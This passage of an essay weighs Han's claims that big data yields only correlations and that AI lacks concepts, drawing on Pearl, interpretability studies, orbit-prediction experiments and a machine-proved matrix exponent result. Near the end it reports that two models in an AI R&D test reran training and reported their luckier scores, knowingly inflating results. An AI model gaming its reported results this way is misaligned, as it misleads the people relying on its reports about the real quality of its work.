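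Pearl's highest level concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether treatment A would have worked for a man whom treatment B failed. Even a perfect trial that confirmed success rates of 83 percent for A and 78 percent for B would not settle this. If A works for everyone B helps and for about 5 more patients in every 100, his chance would have been roughly 5 in 22, or about a quarter. If A instead works for every patient whom B fails, but fails for some whom B would have helped, it would certainly have worked for him. Both possibilities produce the same trial results. To tell which is true, doctors need to know how the treatments work.

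On the question of why something happened, Han and Pearl are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Pearl calls data science "the art of interpreting reality in the light of data" in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*. But his explanations are hypotheses about mechanisms and may turn out to be wrong, whereas Han thinks of understanding as a whole in which thinking comes to rest.

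### Finding causes in records

Records sometimes contain clues about the direction of causation. Suppose that flu and appendicitis are unrelated in the population, but that hospital patients without flu are more likely to have appendicitis than those with it. We would expect this pattern if either illness can put a person in hospital, because a patient who doesn't have one probably has the other. If hospital stays caused both illnesses, the two would be related in the population as well.

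A program can search for such patterns among many variables and discard the causal diagrams that conflict with them. This method, called causal discovery, relies on d-separation, a rule that gives the dependencies that should appear in the data for any causal diagram. Pearl describes the rule as the basic link between causes and probabilities.

Causal discovery still needs assumptions. One is that two things that look unrelated in the data really are unrelated, rather than linked by two influences that cancel out. It also needs some things to be unrelated. In the kidney-stone table, treatment, size and outcome are all related, so the numbers fit both a diagram in which size affects treatment and one in which treatment affects size. On the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl denies that methods that only fit data could ever acquire causal reasoning. Causal discovery doesn't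 contradict this, because it relies on assumptions as well as data.

But large databases can also contain the results of experiments. A company that shows one price to a random half of its customers and another price to the rest can measure the effect of the price from its sales records. However large those records are, they contain causal information because the company assigned the prices at random. Han's statement that big data supplies only correlations is therefore true of passively collected data but not of experimental data.

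### Predicting people without understanding them

Elsewhere in *Psychopolitics*, Han suggests that big data may be able to read desires that people do not know they have. His example is a woman who craves a particular product at a certain stage of pregnancy and buys it without knowing why, unaware of the correlation behind her craving. He compares data mining to a film camera, whose slow motion shows movements nobody had noticed, and describes a "digital unconscious" through which companies and governments might control the behaviour of whole populations. A few pages later, however, he says that the knowledge big data promises is absolute ignorance.

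In a real case similar to his example, analysts at the American retailer Target worked out that certain customers were pregnant from their purchases of vitamins, lotions and cotton balls, according to the New Statesman. This poses a problem for Han's ladder because pregnancy explains why lotions and vitamins turn up in the same basket, so the analysts had found a C for their A and B, though they could recognise it only because they already knew what pregnancy was.

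Han's best reply is that control requires prediction, not comprehension. In the same book, he calls what big data produces "knowledge for the sake of domination". A shop can make money from a craving that neither the customer nor the shop understands. Lushetich makes much of the same argument in *Chained to the Digital Camp*, but as a criticism of Han. She finds his account too humanistic, and suggests that data systems may control people through speed, stimulus and response, without engaging the human psyche at all. She does credit Han with foreseeing that political campaigns would use big data to aim messages at individual voters.

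The reply needs one correction, because prediction alone does not give control. Suppose a shop sends vouchers for lotion to 1,000 women it believes are pregnant, and 600 of them buy some. The shop has chosen its customers well, but if the same 600 would have bought lotion anyway, the vouchers have changed nothing. To steer its customers, the shop has to know how an intervention, here the voucher, changes what they buy. It can learn this without understanding the craving, by sending vouchers to a random half of the women and comparing what the two halves buy.

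With this correction, Han can consistently say that big data is used to control people without helping anyone understand them. But he has to give up two other claims. He can't say that big data yields only correlations, because if companies steer people as effectively as he fears, they know some causes. He also can't say that our digital traces are an extremely precise likeness of our souls, because a shop may know exactly which voucher works on a pregnant woman and nothing about what the pregnancy means to her.

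In a review of Han's *Psychopolitics*, the journalist James F. Kelly (2019) notes that the book does away with the class of owners and has everyone exploiting themselves, which leaves it unclear who is in control. Han himself describes Acxiom, a company that trades in the personal data of about 300 million Americans and labels the least valuable people "waste". This example suggests that Acxiom's customers have some of the control, since they are not exploiting themselves when they buy the data.

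### Objections to Han's method

Some critics object to the way Han argues. Bengoetxea (2022), in *Desmontando a Han*, calls Han's work a "pseudo-critique" and Han himself the John Grisham of philosophy. He says Han strings together short quotations and suppositions without arguing for them, and that the obscurity makes readers feel they have understood something deep. His main example is the word "transparency", which he thinks Han uses to dress up the familiar subject of lost privacy.

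Bengoetxea deals almost entirely with an earlier book, *The Transparency Society*, on the grounds that Han repeats himself from book to book. The complaint about the word "transparency" also applies to *Psychopolitics*, where it sometimes means that data supposedly show the world without distortion, and sometimes that people can no longer hide what they do. These meanings differ because a company may see everything its customers buy and still misread it, as Google did with flu searches. The label "pseudo-critique" goes too far, however, because Han's claim that a correlation doesn't explain itself is true and clear enough to test.

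Chang Pérez (2024), in *La Tecnología Digital en la Filosofía de Byung-Chul Han*, a master's thesis from Colombia, objects that Han never says what he means by digital technology. He suspects a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Han's remarks about numbers are open to this charge. A single pulse reading is not a narrative, but a year of readings could still show a doctor how a patient's illness developed. It is also a fallacy to assume that what is true of one use of a technology is true of all its uses. Self-tracking may be a poor way to gain self-knowledge, but that is no objection to monitoring premature babies for infections.

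Figueroa Guevara defends Han in *Filosofía del Tiempo y el Trabajo en la Era Tecnológica*, arguing that his books are conceptually dense and reading them as philosophical "variations" with roots in Heidegger and Hegel. This is a fair answer to the complaint about repetition, since a writer may return to a theme to develop it. But it doesn't resolve the problem with Han's ladder of knowledge, where the level that matters most for big data is his own addition to Hegel.

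Almeyda Sarmiento (2026), in *Byung-Chul Han no tiene la culpa (de que lo queramos tanto)*, answers a December 2025 article that accused Han of winning a philosophy prize without philosophising. He says that Han's books do more than describe the present, and that they form a project of resistance to "psychopower", power that works through people's minds. This may well be the right reading, and it would excuse much exaggeration. But people who want to resist this power need to know how it works, including whether a company has merely noticed a pattern in their behaviour or has run experiments to find what changes it.

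## Whether machines trained on data can form concepts

Han extended his argument from big data to artificial intelligence in *Non-things*, published in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. He argues that AI computes correlations without grasping them, so it remains at the lowest level of the hierarchy of knowledge he takes from Hegel. In *The Crisis of Narration* he is blunter, writing, "Artificial intelligence can do without the conceptual." He also reuses his pun on counting: "Intelligence computes and counts. Spirit, however, recounts." He says that only Spirit can put things in a new order.

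Han makes two claims about machines without distinguishing them. The first, about knowledge, is that machines have no concepts, so they cannot know why two things belong together. The second, about experience, is that thinking starts from a mood and machines have no moods, so nothing they do is thinking, however good the results. Either claim could be true without the other. A frightened dog has a mood and probably few concepts, and a machine might have concepts without feeling anything. We can learn a fair amount about the first claim from experiments, but very little about the second.

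### Mood and the idiot

In *the idiots revolution* (2023), a magazine essay that repeats the argument of *Non-things*, Han writes that the world affects people before they capture it in concepts. "The first thought image is goosebumps," he says, and AI is "incapable of thinking, for the very reason that it cannot get goosebumps".

The idea comes from Heidegger, whose concept of mood (*Stimmung*) was the subject of Han's doctoral thesis. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that we must already be in a mood for things to matter to us, so moods are more than private feelings that colour a world we have already perceived. Someone incapable of fear could measure a cliff to the nearest centimetre and never find it threatening. On this account, even a scientist's calm is a mood. Heidegger later wrote that philosophy begins in certain moods, such as the wonder of the Greeks.

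Han concludes from this that thinking starts with "a totality that precedes concepts" and only then turns to particular facts. A historian might find Sparta uncanny before she knows much about it, and this feeling may lead her to the helots.

Han's account of how thinking begins is plausible for people, but goosebumps are a poor image for it. For Heidegger, people are always in some mood, whereas goosebumps are rare. A bookkeeper checking figures on a dull afternoon is in a mood in Heidegger's sense, but nothing has gripped her. If Han requires only a mood, goosebumps are irrelevant, but if he requires people to be gripped, most human thinking doesn't qualify either. And even if human thinking always begins this way, it doesn't follow that all thinking must, just as human dependence on oxygen doesn't show that all thinking requires it.

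The "idiot" of *Psychopolitics*, who stays off the network, returns in *Non-things* as a kind of thinker. Han borrows him from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who says that philosophers play the idiot. Socrates says he knows nothing, and Descartes doubts everything he has learned. They set aside the options everyone else is choosing between. Han argues that intelligence only chooses among options already given, and that AI is too intelligent to be an idiot. This argument is easier to check than the claim about goosebumps, because it implies that machines should not come up with anything really new.

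### Features shared across languages

If a language model had learned only which words tend to follow which, its handling of French and Chinese should have little in common, since texts in the two languages share hardly any words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examines what happens inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's activity at any moment consists of many numbers that mean little individually. The researchers trained a second network to rewrite this activity as a combination of "features", each active for a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of Texas. They could then trace how features affect one another.

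Anthropic researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages, while other features represented the language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model still answered in each language but gave a word similar to "small". The shared features played a larger part in this model than in a smaller, less capable one. Anthropic calls the result "a degree of conceptual universality".

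*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses models trained on different mixtures of languages to test whether a model simply learns English and translates. It reports that representations shared across languages appeared even when no language dominated the training data.

Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to Han's ladder. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The replacement is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so it shows that the model was using the intermediate step. Texas is also a modest version of Han's C, since it is the reason Dallas and Austin belong together in that sentence.

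Hegel would not have called Texas a Concept, but most of what people call concepts would also fail his standard, and if Han applies it to machines, he must apply it to people too. In the ordinary sense, someone who can recognise opposites in three languages and apply the idea to new words has the concept of an opposite. The main doubt is about the method, because the second network only approximates the first, and the researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also named the features themselves, after seeing what activated them.

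### Orbits without gravity

The best experimental support for Han comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

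Vafa and his colleagues tested whether a machine that had learned to predict the motion of planets, as Kepler did, would also arrive at Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

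The researchers then gave the network some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Someone who knows Newton's law should need few examples, but the network did badly. To see what it was doing instead, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all absurd. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), so distance had no effect. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

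A smaller test used three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and the force at 10 of 450 moments, though the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining moments were poor, yet all three could have recited Newton's law. A student who knows a formula by heart but doesn't notice when it applies hasn't understood it very well, and Han could fairly say the same of these models.

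But the orbit network's failure has a more ordinary explanation. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated label. The network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. It therefore could not work out distances, which the law of gravity depends on.

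Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and also changed how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's physics, two recent positions are enough. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)<sup>2</sup>

where a is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity, which depends on where the planet is now. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out something like a. When the researchers looked inside such a network, they could read off the force with an R² of about 0.999. A network that saw 100 positions represented the force less well, at about 0.9, but it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. It had become a Keplerian.

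The Keplerian network also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to errors than calculating from two. Training Vafa's network only to predict therefore did not push it toward learning gravity. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects prediction alone to produce explanation, and Han is right to distrust that hope. But it doesn't show that machines cannot represent causes. Liu and colleagues did have to supply the assumption, which they knew from Newton, that only the recent past matters. The network's output did not include a law, and they found the force inside the network because they knew what to look for.

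### An exponent of 9/4

A mathematical proof is a harder case for Han, because it establishes that something must be true, which no correlation can do. In November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By repeatedly splitting large matrices into four blocks, he reduced the total to about n<sup>2.81</sup>. The exponent, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n<sup>2</sup> entries to write down. By 2024 mathematicians had found methods with an exponent of about 2.371, and many expected the true value to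 be 2.

In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes how the model's two results fit together. In October OpenAI published a proof that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. In November it published a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes a trillion multiplications with the school method. According to the November paper, every method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted.

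The second proof supposes that some method beats 9/4. One could then use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a minimum that the model had proved separately. That is impossible, so no such method exists. To connect matrices with lists of words, the paper assigns each tensor (a table of numbers that may have more than two dimensions) a number that behaves like a distance. For matrix multiplication, the geometry of these distances gives the ratio 9/4.

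No amount of data on algorithms could have established this, because there would always be other algorithms that hadn't been tried. Someone who plotted the best known exponents since 1969 would have seen them fall and then level off, and might have wrongly guessed that 2.37 was near the limit or that a new idea would bring them down to 2.

A computer can check the reasoning, so readers don't have to trust the model that produced it. OpenAI wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), reports that it rebuilt the proof independently and two different checking programs accepted it.

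Han's own categories make this awkward for him. He contrasts additive knowledge with the *Schluss*, the conclusion that closes a line of thought, and a proof is a clear example of a *Schluss*. He also expects a concept to show why things belong together. The notion of price does this for the costs of multiplying matrices and finding repeated words, a connection hardly anyone would guess from the two tasks.

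The proof is also hard to describe as a choice among given options, because the model picked it from all possible sequences of symbols only in the sense that Kant picked the *Critique of Pure Reason* from all possible sequences of letters.

### Failing to invent

Other attempts by models to invent something new have gone badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models invent a way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method or had access to the internet, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

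GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. Statisticians warn data miners against this mistake, but the models' notes show they knew it would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

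On this task the models stayed close to the options they had been given, much as Han would predict. But Epoch compared them with a single human success, which plenty of capable researchers would also fail to match in 3,000 hours of computing. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, but still couldn't fully reproduce its gain. At least part of their trouble was in carrying out an idea they already had, which an inability to form concepts does not explain very well.

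### Whether any result could count against Han

Han can reply that a proof by a machine is still calculation. The model produces its text one symbol at a time, largely by multiplying matrices, and the program that checks the proof certainly understands nothing. On this view, understanding began when people read the result. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the October bound, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explains the argument to other specialists.

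This reply is too general, because it could be made to anything a machine might do. If a model discovered a new law of physics and explained it to schoolchildren, that would be calculation too. The claim that machines have no concepts would then follow from the decision to call everything they do calculation, and no experiment could support or refute it. Vafa's orbit results would be no evidence for Han, because a success would not have counted against him. Describing a machine's parts also does little to show that it cannot think, since people think and their brain cells can be described as exchanging charged particles.

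Han could avoid the problem by naming something that a machine with concepts could do. His remark that only Spirit can put things in a new order might provide such a test, if putting things in a new order means finding a connection that changes how people see a subject. But then the answer would depend on the machine and the task. The model that proved the 9/4 theorem seems to pass, while the orbit network and the two models in Epoch's test fail. The claim that machines can't form concepts would be reduced to the true but much less interesting claim that many machines often don't.

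If a machine can produce a proof and answer questions about it, Han can deny that it understands the proof only by appealing to mood. A student who did the same would get full marks, and no examiner would ask what the student felt. To judge the machine differently, Han needs a relevant difference between them, and the only one he offers is that the student can be affected by the world. His claim about knowledge therefore depends on his claim about experience.

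The history of the exponent partly supports that second claim, though not in the way Han would want. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), specialists' opinions about whether ω is 2 came down to "a sense of how the world should be". This sense, which is close to what Heidegger meant by mood, kept people working on the problem for decades, but it also led many of them to expect the wrong answer. A machine found the right answer, and as far as anyone knows, it has no such sense. So mood may explain why people care about a question without being necessary for answering it.

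Caring about a question can still help people recognise its answer. On the way to 9/4, the model proved that the circuits needed to test a list for repeats must grow faster than the list itself. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this answered a question open since the 1970s, and that two outside mathematicians had to point this out. They recognised the result because people in their field had wanted the question answered. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed, although the people there can presumably be moved by ideas too.
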